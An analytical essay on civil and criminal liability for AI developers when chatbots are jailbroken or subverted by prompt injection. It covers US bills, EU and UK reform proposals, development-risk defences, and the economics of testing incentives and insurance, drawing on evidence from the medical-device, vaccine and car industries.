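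On 30 September 2026, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Criminal liability would make undiscoverability more important, because serious crimes usually require proof of what the defendant knew or intended. A prosecutor would struggle to convict a company that did not know the jailbreak existed, but would have a much easier case against one that had ignored a researcher's report of it.

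Courts may change the law without waiting for Congress. In 2024 the American Law Institute began work on principles of civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. The principles, like the Institute's Restatements, will not be binding. But many American judges adopted the second Restatement's rule on strict liability, and some may borrow from the new principles if legislators leave gaps.

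### The European proposal to move the burden of proof

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would not have changed the undiscoverability argument, but it would have made it easier to prove the link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. It applied to fault-based claims under national law, which can cover some losses outside product liability. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the system's output, or to its failure to produce one. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the court could also have ordered disclosure of evidence, and presumed a breach if the company did not comply.

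The neighbour would first have had to prove that the company was at fault. The company would have argued that no reasonable developer could have found the method, and the presumption would not have helped her rebut that argument. If she had proved fault, the presumption could have spared her from proving that better testing would have made the chatbot refuse, which is hard to prove about a language model. But an ordinary chatbot is not usually high-risk, so the presumption would have applied only if she persuaded the court that proving this link was excessively difficult. She would still have had to prove that the output led to her injury.

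The proposal would have helped most where the developer had clearly been careless and the dispute was about whether that carelessness caused the harm. It would have done little in a case about a jailbreak that was truly hard to find.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, the parties that support its president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed about the withdrawal in the European Parliament. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called it "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold its manufacturer liable and nobody calls the charger innovative.

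From 9 December the 2024 Directive will treat AI systems as products, which is much of what van Sparrentak seeks with her comparison. She also wants a liability act to cover testing and development. That would fill a gap, since the Directive lets a company escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market. But this gap has little to do with jailbreaks of a chatbot that is already on sale.

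Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has taken the same view of the risks from AI agents. This answer is incomplete on compensation, because regulators can fine a company under the AI Act but the money doesn't go to the person in hospital. Not everyone on the centre right agrees with Kokalari, either. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, named the German centre-right member Axel Voss among those who have spoken of gaps in the law.

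Only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind, so supporters of a new act can press for a proposal but cannot make one. Virkkunen's comments suggest that the Commission is in no hurry to do so.

### Keeping the British defence for software

Britain is considering extending its product liability law to AI while keeping the defence that developers would most like to use. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. According to its project page, *Product liability*, the Commission provisionally proposes to define "product" to include software and AI systems, and to keep the existing defences, updated so that they "continue to work effectively in cases concerning digital products".

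If Parliament retained the development risk defence without amending it, section 4(1)(e) of the Consumer Protection Act would keep its distinctive British wording, which bases the test on what similar producers could be expected to discover. Parliament would have kept that test after leaving the EU and knowing about the old dispute over the wording. A developer could therefore argue that judges should now read the words as they stand, instead of giving them the European meaning that Mr Justice Burton did.

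The word "updates" matters most for the date at which knowledge is judged. Section 4(1)(e) tests knowledge at "the relevant time", which for a manufacturer is when it supplied the product. That date works for a pushchair but not for a chatbot that changes every few weeks. According to The Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU*, an earlier Law Commission questionnaire asked whether the defence should be available for products that makers keep updating, or whether Parliament should amend it.

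Britain could state clearly whether the amended defence covers only the first supply or the whole period in which the company can update the chatbot. The EU left this unclear by using "or" in Article 11(1)(e).

The Law Commission also proposes expanding the definition of "supply" to include downloads and other digital means. This wider definition might strengthen the argument that each big update or monthly payment is a new sale, which would make the relevant date later without changing the defence itself.

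Another proposal would help claimants at the earlier stage of proving a defect. Where there are "exceptional evidential difficulties", a court could presume that the product was defective unless the developer rebutted the presumption. The proposal would also provide a way to share the risk in such cases. A claimant might well qualify if the company had deleted her conversation and she could no longer test the version that hurt her. But the presumption would establish only that the product was defective, so the developer could still argue under section 4(1)(e) that nobody could have discovered the defect.

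The Law Commission would also change the long-stop, the deadline after which nobody can sue, even if the injury appears later. The period would restart when a producer substantially modified its product, and it would last 25 years in cases of latent harm. These changes would seldom matter to a jailbreak claim, because injuries from poison gas appear quickly, but the restart would stop the developer of an old and much-altered chatbot from relying on its original launch date.

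People who want reform disagree about what it should do. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) records concerns about the present law from industry groups, consumer groups, lawyers and insurers. It adds that good rules let insurers price the risks of new technology. For a jailbreak, an insurer would mainly want to know which date counts and whether the general risk defeats the defence. Freshfields told the Law Commission that "overly dramatic, pro-claimant reforms" would burden businesses and make Britain less attractive to investors. Keeping the defences partly meets that objection, but a consumer group could fairly ask why a software company should have an excuse that strict liability seems to rule out.

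The Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. Parliament would then have to pass a law, so a person hurt by a jailbreak in 2027 will almost certainly have to sue under the present Act.

### Pressure from the British government and Parliament

The government has promised a second consultation that may affect liability for prompt injections more than for jailbreaks. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government said in its October 2026 budget that it would "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The consultation is due to start in 2027 and build on the Law Commission's work. Ministers have not said whether they want to let victims sue, impose duties on software companies, or both.

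Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, has argued that the industry already knows how to build secure products but has too little commercial reason to do so. This is a good argument for liability over ordinary software flaws, but it applies poorly to chatbots because developers say openly that they do not know how to build one that resists every attack. It still applies to a developer that leaves out a filter its competitors use.

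The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against making vendors liable, saying it would stifle innovation. Similar proposals stalled for years in the United States because people could not agree on a standard of care. A British law on cyber breaches would run into the same difficulty with prompt injections, because somebody would have to decide whether a chatbot that resists 99.8% of them is good enough.

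Who pays may also depend on contracts between companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of Parliament, found that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models. The Committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For a general weakness in a model's refusals, that is usually the developer, because a shop that connects a chatbot to its website can't retrain the model. The AI LEAD Act would address the same problem by prohibiting developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers.

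### Immunity and safe harbours

Some American bills would instead protect developers that meet certain conditions, whether or not anyone could have discovered the weakness. The RISE Act, which the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI system to serve a client. The developer would have to publish documents explaining how the system works and where it fails, and would lose the immunity if it had been reckless. The reasoning is that a trained professional can check the output and already owes the client a duty of care.

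That would not help the hypothetical company, whose subscriber was using a consumer chatbot at home. But suppose, in a version of the prompt injection example, a doctor asks an AI system to summarise a medical web page, a hidden command changes the dose, and the patient is hurt. It might help the developer there, and if so, the developer would not need to argue about discoverability. The patient could still sue the doctor, who would have had little chance of spotting a command that is invisible to human readers.

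An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for much larger disasters. It covered "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, and protected developers of very large models if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in spring 2026, and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois passed a separate frontier safety law later that year.

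The threshold would, oddly, have required victims of larger harms to prove more. The neighbour in the stairwell could have sued for ordinary negligence, because one injured person is not a critical harm, but if the subscriber had used the same jailbreak to poison 100 people, all of them would have had to prove recklessness. The bill would have made the most difference to developers that were careless without being reckless, because a developer that behaves reasonably already has a defence to negligence. This weakens the argument supporters could make that a single catastrophe might bankrupt a reasonable developer.

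A liability shield can also depend on outside certification. An early version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have given a developer a defence in injury suits if a private body approved by the state had certified its model. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. Certification is a more demanding condition than publication because an outsider has to examine the safeguards. However, a certificate is poor evidence about a jailbreak that researchers publish months later.

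The AI LEAD Act rejects this kind of protection. A product that breaks a safety statute or regulation counts as defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce. The court "may consider" compliance with the rule, but compliance does not settle the matter in the developer's favour. A company that had followed every safety rule would still have to answer a claimant's expert who says one more filter would have stopped the jailbreak.

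## Do these defences encourage or discourage safety work?

Supporters of the AI LEAD Act expect liability to make developers more careful, while its opponents expect it to stifle innovation. A defence for undiscoverable jailbreaks reduces what a company pays for missing a weakness, which might tempt it to search less. But if no search could have found the weakness, holding the company liable may only raise prices or keep a useful product off the market.

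### Choosing how hard to search

Suppose the invented company suspects before release that its chatbot has one serious weakness. Left unfixed, it will cause $20 million in injuries. Fixing it would cost $5 million in computing and lost customers, but the company has to find it first, and even an exhaustive search using every technique known anywhere has a one in ten chance of missing it. All these numbers are invented.

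| Search | Cost of search | Chance of finding the weakness | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $20 million |
| Basic | $2 million | 40% | $16 million |
| Thorough | $6 million | 80% | $14 million |
| Exhaustive | $9 million | 90% | $15.5 million |

The last column adds up the costs of the search, the expected repair and the expected injuries. A thorough search costs $6 million, has an 80% chance of leading to a $5 million repair, and leaves a 20% chance of $20 million in injuries. Its expected total of $14 million is the lowest, so a thorough search is the right amount of searching. An exhaustive search would cost another $3 million and save only $1.5 million. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* points out that removing every risk from most products makes no economic sense.

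The company, however, will look at its own costs, and these depend on the legal rule:

| Search | Strict liability, no defence | Strict liability, defence based on the most advanced knowledge | Negligence, if courts require a thorough search | Liability only for weaknesses the company knew about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $18 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Basic | $16 million | $14 million | $16 million | $4 million |
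| Thorough | $14 million | $12 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Exhaustive | $15.5 million | $13.5 million | $13.5 million | $13.5 million |

Under strict liability with no defence, the company pays for every injury, so its costs match society's and it chooses the thorough search. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed more generally that strict liability gives a firm the right incentive to learn about the dangers it creates. This holds only if the company pays for the whole harm and no more. If only two in five injured people recover anything, expected damages fall to $8 million, and the cheapest choice is not to search at all. If punitive awards double the damages, the exhaustive search becomes the cheapest choice, and the company searches more than is worthwhile for society.

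Negligence also leads the company to search thoroughly, but only if courts set a thorough search as the standard. If they accept a basic search because rivals do no more, the company will do only that, since it then pays $4 million in all. If they require an exhaustive search, the company will comply, because $13.5 million is slightly less than the $14 million it would pay for a thorough search and the resulting damages.

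The last column is the most worrying, because a company that is liable only for what it knew can avoid liability by not looking for problems. No legal system described so far has quite that rule, but a developer that uses its own ignorance as a defence is asking for something close to it.

### What the European defence changes

The European defence reduces the company's costs by $2 million however much it searches, because there is always a one in ten chance that nobody could have found the weakness. The thorough search therefore remains the cheapest option. The practical advantage of judging a developer by the most advanced accessible knowledge, rather than by what it actually knew, is that the developer gains nothing from ignorance.

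The advantage disappears if courts judge the defence by ordinary industry practice, as the European Commission feared they would under the British wording. The company would then pay only for harm from weaknesses that a basic search would have found. A basic search would cost it $4 million in total and a thorough one $10 million, so it would search too little.

Even in its strict form, the defence weakens the incentive to invent new ways of searching. Suppose $1 million of research would produce a technique for finding weaknesses that existing techniques miss, with a one in ten chance of replacing $20 million in injuries with a $5 million repair. The expected saving is $1.5 million, so a company liable for the injuries would fund the research. But under the defence the company already owes nothing for those injuries, so the research would only add to its expenses. Publishing the technique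 would also narrow the defence for the whole industry.

The hindsight rule that New Jersey once applied to asbestos companies does not have this drawback, because it makes companies liable for undiscoverable dangers too. It is hard to tell how much this matters for AI. Under any of these rules, a company has too little reason to develop new techniques, because rivals can copy published ones for free. Governments also fund some of this research, as Britain does through the AI Security Institute.

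The defence can also affect whether the company releases the chatbot at all. If the company searches thoroughly, the weakness costs it $14 million without the defence and $12 million with it. A company that expects to earn $13 million before these costs will therefore release the chatbot only if it has the defence. If the chatbot is worth $30 million to users and everyone else, the defence allows the release of a useful product. If it is worth only $13 million, the defence allows the company to sell a product that costs more than it is worth, and injured people bear part of the cost.

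### Does testing create evidence for claimants?

So far the model assumes that courts can see how hard the company searched and what caused each injury, but much of the evidence for both comes from the company itself. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives companies a reason not to test, because test results can help a claimant prove that the product caused the harm and can expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the risk. He compares this with litigation over toxic substances, where the problem is familiar.

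Suppose that claimants in the model always win if the company has test records, but win only half the time if it has none. Under strict liability with no defence, skipping the search then costs the company $10 million, compared with $14 million for a thorough search. The company again saves money by not searching, even though this rule was supposed to remove that incentive.

European law partly corrects this. The developer must prove the defence, which is very hard without records showing that someone searched, and it gains little by hiding records that a court has ordered it to disclose. In most American states the claimant has to prove more, so missing records help the developer more. Negligence law also gives developers some reason to test, since records of testing can help them win, but strict liability without the defence gives them much less reason.

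*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) offers some evidence on how lawyers use safety records. It studied 45 leading medical device companies between 1995 and 2020. Device makers send reports of injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration, which normally publishes them. But from 1999 to 2019, the agency let makers of about 100 types of device send many reports to a database hidden from the public, which eventually held 5.8 million of them. Litigation became more likely as published reports accumulated, but not as hidden ones did.

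This supports the worry about publishing more than the worry about testing, since the companies that hid reports had still collected them. It suggests that a developer may test thoroughly but disclose little. The confidential incident reports that California and New York require could reduce the temptation to withhold results, though confidentiality also makes it harder for injured people to discover that they have a claim.

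Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could address the problem more directly by making a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. In the example above, an expected penalty of a little over $4 million for not searching would make the thorough search the cheapest choice again. Courts would still need to learn of the harm, so he doubts that penalties alone would be enough.

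### What happened to research in other industries

No study has measured how the development risk defence affects safety work. The Italian foundation that studied it for the European Commission found that companies rarely used it, which leaves little to measure. Economists have instead looked at how research and safety change when liability as a whole goes up or down.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturing firms that faced different liability costs. At the average level, these costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. Low to moderate costs went with more new products, while very high costs went with fewer. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of liability from other differences between firms, but it fits the model, in which moderate damages encourage a search and excessive ones lead to waste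 or withdrawal.

The clearest evidence that liability can stop research comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer and could afford to pay. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits, and large chemical companies began to stop supplying makers of all kinds of implants.

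Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used patents to measure the effect. They excluded jaw and breast implants and compared patents on all other implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American companies, which relied more on the suppliers that withdrew, cut back more than foreign ones. The suppliers' own research on polymers showed no significant fall. Galasso and Luo again describe the effect on implants as large in the published version of the paper (2022).

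In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. That timing fits the explanation but does not prove it. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the benefit of any injuries avoided.

They also expected the same problem in AI, where a few large suppliers serve many start-ups. A model developer could refuse to supply a small medical company if a single lawsuit might cost more than the account would earn. DuPont faced the same choice, because implants brought in a tiny part of its revenue. A company whose main business is a consumer chatbot can't drop its customers so easily. The implant study is therefore better evidence about supplying models to risky businesses than about the stairwell case.

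When lawsuits targeted device makers themselves, the damage to research was smaller and temporary. Galasso and Luo (2024) found that a company became about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the category under litigation. The litigation typically lasted seven years, and new products returned to their earlier level from about the second year after it ended. The company's other categories did not suffer, and patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were also safer, judging by reports of death and injury.

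One likely reason for the delay is that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit, in case the change looks like an admission. A chatbot developer could not reasonably wait seven years, because it has to update its filters long before a case ends. But the same advice could make it slower to announce a fix or explain its purpose.

### The vaccine scheme

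Childhood vaccines offer an example of what happens when legislators reduce liability. Three American makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) vaccine faced four lawsuits in 1980 and 73 in 1984. Over the same period, the average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. Production costs were rising too, and the market was fairly small. By 1986 only two companies still made the DTP vaccine, and only one made a polio vaccine.

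That year Congress created a federal scheme, funded by a tax on each dose, to compensate people for unavoidable vaccine injuries. People can still sue over injuries that the manufacturer could have avoided. Lederle, the company in the antibiotic case, later told the trade publication Pink Sheet that suits against DTP suppliers had fallen from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989. The company's vaccine cost 13% less than in 1986, even with a tax of $4.56 a dose.

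*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) compares the four types of vaccine that the scheme first affected with types that it did not affect, using data from 1980 to 1995. Production of the protected vaccines rose, but development, measured by clinical trials, showed no general response. Development did respond when Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, began to pay for certain vaccines. That policy also raised production three to six times as much as the liability scheme did.

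Protection from lawsuits therefore seems to have kept vaccines on the market without doing much to bring new ones into development. AI companies are not leaving the chatbot market, so the best argument for the vaccine scheme hardly applies to them. The scheme is more interesting as a way to pay injured people without arguing over what anyone could have discovered. A levy on chatbot subscriptions could fund compensation for the neighbour in the stairwell, however hard the jailbreak was to find. However, a flat levy would give developers no reason to search for jailbreaks, because careful and careless developers would pay the same amount per subscriber.

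### Cars and light aircraft

Better evidence on safety itself comes from cars, and it gives little support to the view that liability makes products safer. John Graham studied American motor vehicle deaths between 1950 and 1988 and found no detectable effect of liability on the number of deaths, according to *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010). He also examined five dangers, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that manufacturers had responded mainly to pressure from regulators and fear for their reputations. Other studies attribute a large fall in deaths to federal safety standards.

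The record for light aircraft is similar. The industry's spending on liability claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but fatal accidents fell no faster than before. Nelson and Drews, whom Polinsky and Shavell cite, found that strict liability had increased the accident rate because it held back sales of new planes and people kept flying older ones. Liability for chatbots could also increase harm if hosted chatbots became so expensive or cautious that users switched to downloaded models that never refuse requests.

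These studies do not show that lawsuits are useless. A modest safety improvement in a few car models might not be visible in national death rates, because fatal crashes have many other causes. Lawsuits can also improve safety indirectly, by prompting regulators to act or by affecting a company's reputation. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that claimants' lawyers have helped to start car recalls by investigating defects. If a lawsuit uncovers a danger and a regulator then orders the repair, a study may attribute the improvement to the regulator.

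The comparison with cars also depends on how much regulation there is. Philipson, Sun and Goldman, writing about medicines, argue that liability raises prices without adding safety if the regulator already requires more testing than liability would prompt. Carmakers and drug companies have long faced detailed safety rules. AI developers face much less regulation, particularly for ordinary household dangers that fall far below the catastrophe thresholds in recent state laws, so liability could add more safety.

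Polinsky and Shavell's sceptical case also covers only claims by customers. A company that injures its customers may lose their business, but strangers have no purchases to withhold, so the economic case for liability towards strangers is stronger. The neighbour is such a stranger. A subscriber might even prefer the chatbot with the weaker refusal, since it turns down fewer of his questions.

### When the company cannot pay

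A rule that makes a company pay for all the harm it causes is of limited use if the company doesn't have the money. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer with assets of $5 billion could cause a disaster costing $200 billion. Without added safeguards, the risk of disaster is 2%. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The first three columns below are his, and the others follow from his numbers:

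| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Total expected cost to everyone | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's cost if a court accepts the regime as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

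The comprehensive regime would be best for society as a whole. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, because bankruptcy limits its loss to $5 billion and other people bear the remaining $195 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant reason to choose either of the stronger regimes, since better precautions can free it from liability altogether.

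His numbers support this for the advanced regime but not for the comprehensive one. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable, the developer will pay $50 million for it to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. If the court insists on the comprehensive regime, as it should, the developer is better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Negligence may therefore produce more care than strict liability in such cases, but still far less than the danger warrants.

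Ramakrishnan warns that a developer expecting a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it might rush out a riskier product in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Liability for one person injured in a stairwell could easily bankrupt a start-up with five employees, though not OpenAI or Google. Yet the threat of a $10 million judgment does little to deter a company with $200,000 in the bank. Strict liability without the defence would affect such a company mainly through its investors and business customers, who may refuse to deal with it unless it has insurance.

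Publishing a model's weights also appeals to small developers because it can leave less evidence against them. A hosted chatbot keeps logs that can show whether it supplied the instructions, but if the model runs on someone else's computer, its developer may have none. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards the riskier form of release, because victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a jury could at least find the decision to publish careless. Strict liability doesn't offset that incentive in this way, and it can't help a victim who can't identify the model.

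### Insurance and prices

Insurance could fill some of these gaps. A well-funded insurer can pay victims whom a small developer could not. It can also charge companies that skip testing more, or refuse to cover them. Mr Justice Burton's ruling in the infected blood case relied partly on producers being able to insure themselves.

That assumption is less secure for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes harm from generative AI from general liability cover. The wording, drafted by Verisk, a company that writes policy forms for the industry, is optional, and a developer may be able to buy a specialised policy instead. But an insurer has to estimate how often claims will succeed, and hardly any cases have been decided. A jailbreak that works on every copy of a model could also produce thousands of claims at once, whereas car crashes mostly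 happen independently.

An insurance exclusion doesn't remove the developer's liability. A large company will pay from its own funds, so it still has a reason to search for jailbreaks. A small one may close, leaving the injured person with whatever public or private health insurance covers. Compulsory insurance would address this only if insurers were willing to sell it at a price small developers could afford.

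Companies will pass some of the cost of liability to their users. After a thorough search, the invented company still expects $4 million in injuries. Polinsky and Shavell report that legal costs in American product liability cases exceed a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. The total would be over $8 million, or more than 80 cents a year for each of 10 million subscribers. That is a small amount for people who benefit from the chatbot, and charging them is arguably fairer than leaving the whole loss with the neighbour. But roughly half of the money would go to legal costs, and the higher price will drive away some users for whom the product was safe.

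Arguing over discoverability adds to legal costs, as the New Jersey judges expected in the asbestos case, and may cost more than a claimant could recover for a modest injury. Removing the defence would simplify individual trials but would probably attract more claims.

### The case for strict liability and the case for negligence

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability because AI behaviour is hard to predict. As Ramakrishnan reports his argument, a negligence claim depends on whether the developer should have taken some further precaution. The claim fails if no precaution available under current science would have prevented the harm, even though the developer chose to release a system it could not fully control. Strict liability would make the developer count that harm as a cost of releasing the system.

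The standard illustration is a lorry driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. If he drives carefully, no court will call him negligent for the extra miles, although they put more pedestrians at risk. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take the longer route only when the view was worth more to him than the expected cost of the extra accidents. A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot with undiscoverable weaknesses faces a similar choice.

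Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless, and that courts already treat some sales this way. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a medicine that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He is right that negligence can cover the decision to release a model. But a chatbot with an occasional weakness is very different from a drug that nobody should take, and a jury would have to weigh its benefits to millions of users. Where those benefits are large, the developer will win and the neighbour will receive nothing. Weil's argument is strongest here, because strict liability would let the developer keep selling the chatbot as long as it paid for the injuries.

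Weil's other main objection is that negligence claimants will struggle to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented their injuries. In the invented example, the company that doesn't search could owe $16 million for injuries that a thorough search would have prevented. If claimants can prove this only a quarter of the time, the company expects to pay $4 million, so it will not spend $10 million on a thorough search and the likely repair.

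Courts have ways to help such claimants prove causation. Ramakrishnan points to *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, that can be enough to prove causation. A claimant could use that reasoning against a developer that skipped its tests before a jailbreak. It is less useful against a developer that tested thoroughly, because that developer may not have been negligent.

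His own argument for negligence relies largely on benefits that a developer cannot charge for. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal money from somebody's digital wallet. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for a theft that resulted from good teaching. It could also discourage companies from publishing models that help defenders find software flaws, since the companies would pay for attacks that used the models but could not charge everyone the models made safer.

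That objection is much weaker for requests the developer has already decided its chatbot should refuse. The public benefits far less from a recipe for poison gas than from programming lessons. But holding developers strictly liable only when their chatbots answer requests they had chosen to refuse would encourage them to refuse fewer. A court or legislature would have to define the dangerous requests itself, rather than rely on the developer's choices, and people would argue about almost everything beyond the obvious cases.

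Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by borrowing a rule from product liability. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The developer could still defend itself with its test records, so it would still have a reason to test. Like the European presumption for obvious malfunctions, the rule would help the man hurt by the prompt injection more than it would help the neighbour.

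Ramakrishnan is also open to strict product liability for a narrow class of extreme malfunctions, which brings him closer to Weil. They differ more over disasters that no company could pay for. Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases, where the company can pay, to reflect the much larger harm that the same conduct might have caused. This would give developers a reason to try to prevent a disaster, if courts could use a minor incident to estimate the very small probability of something that has never occurred. Ramakrishnan would rather have governments or independent experts check a developer's testing before anyone gets hurt.
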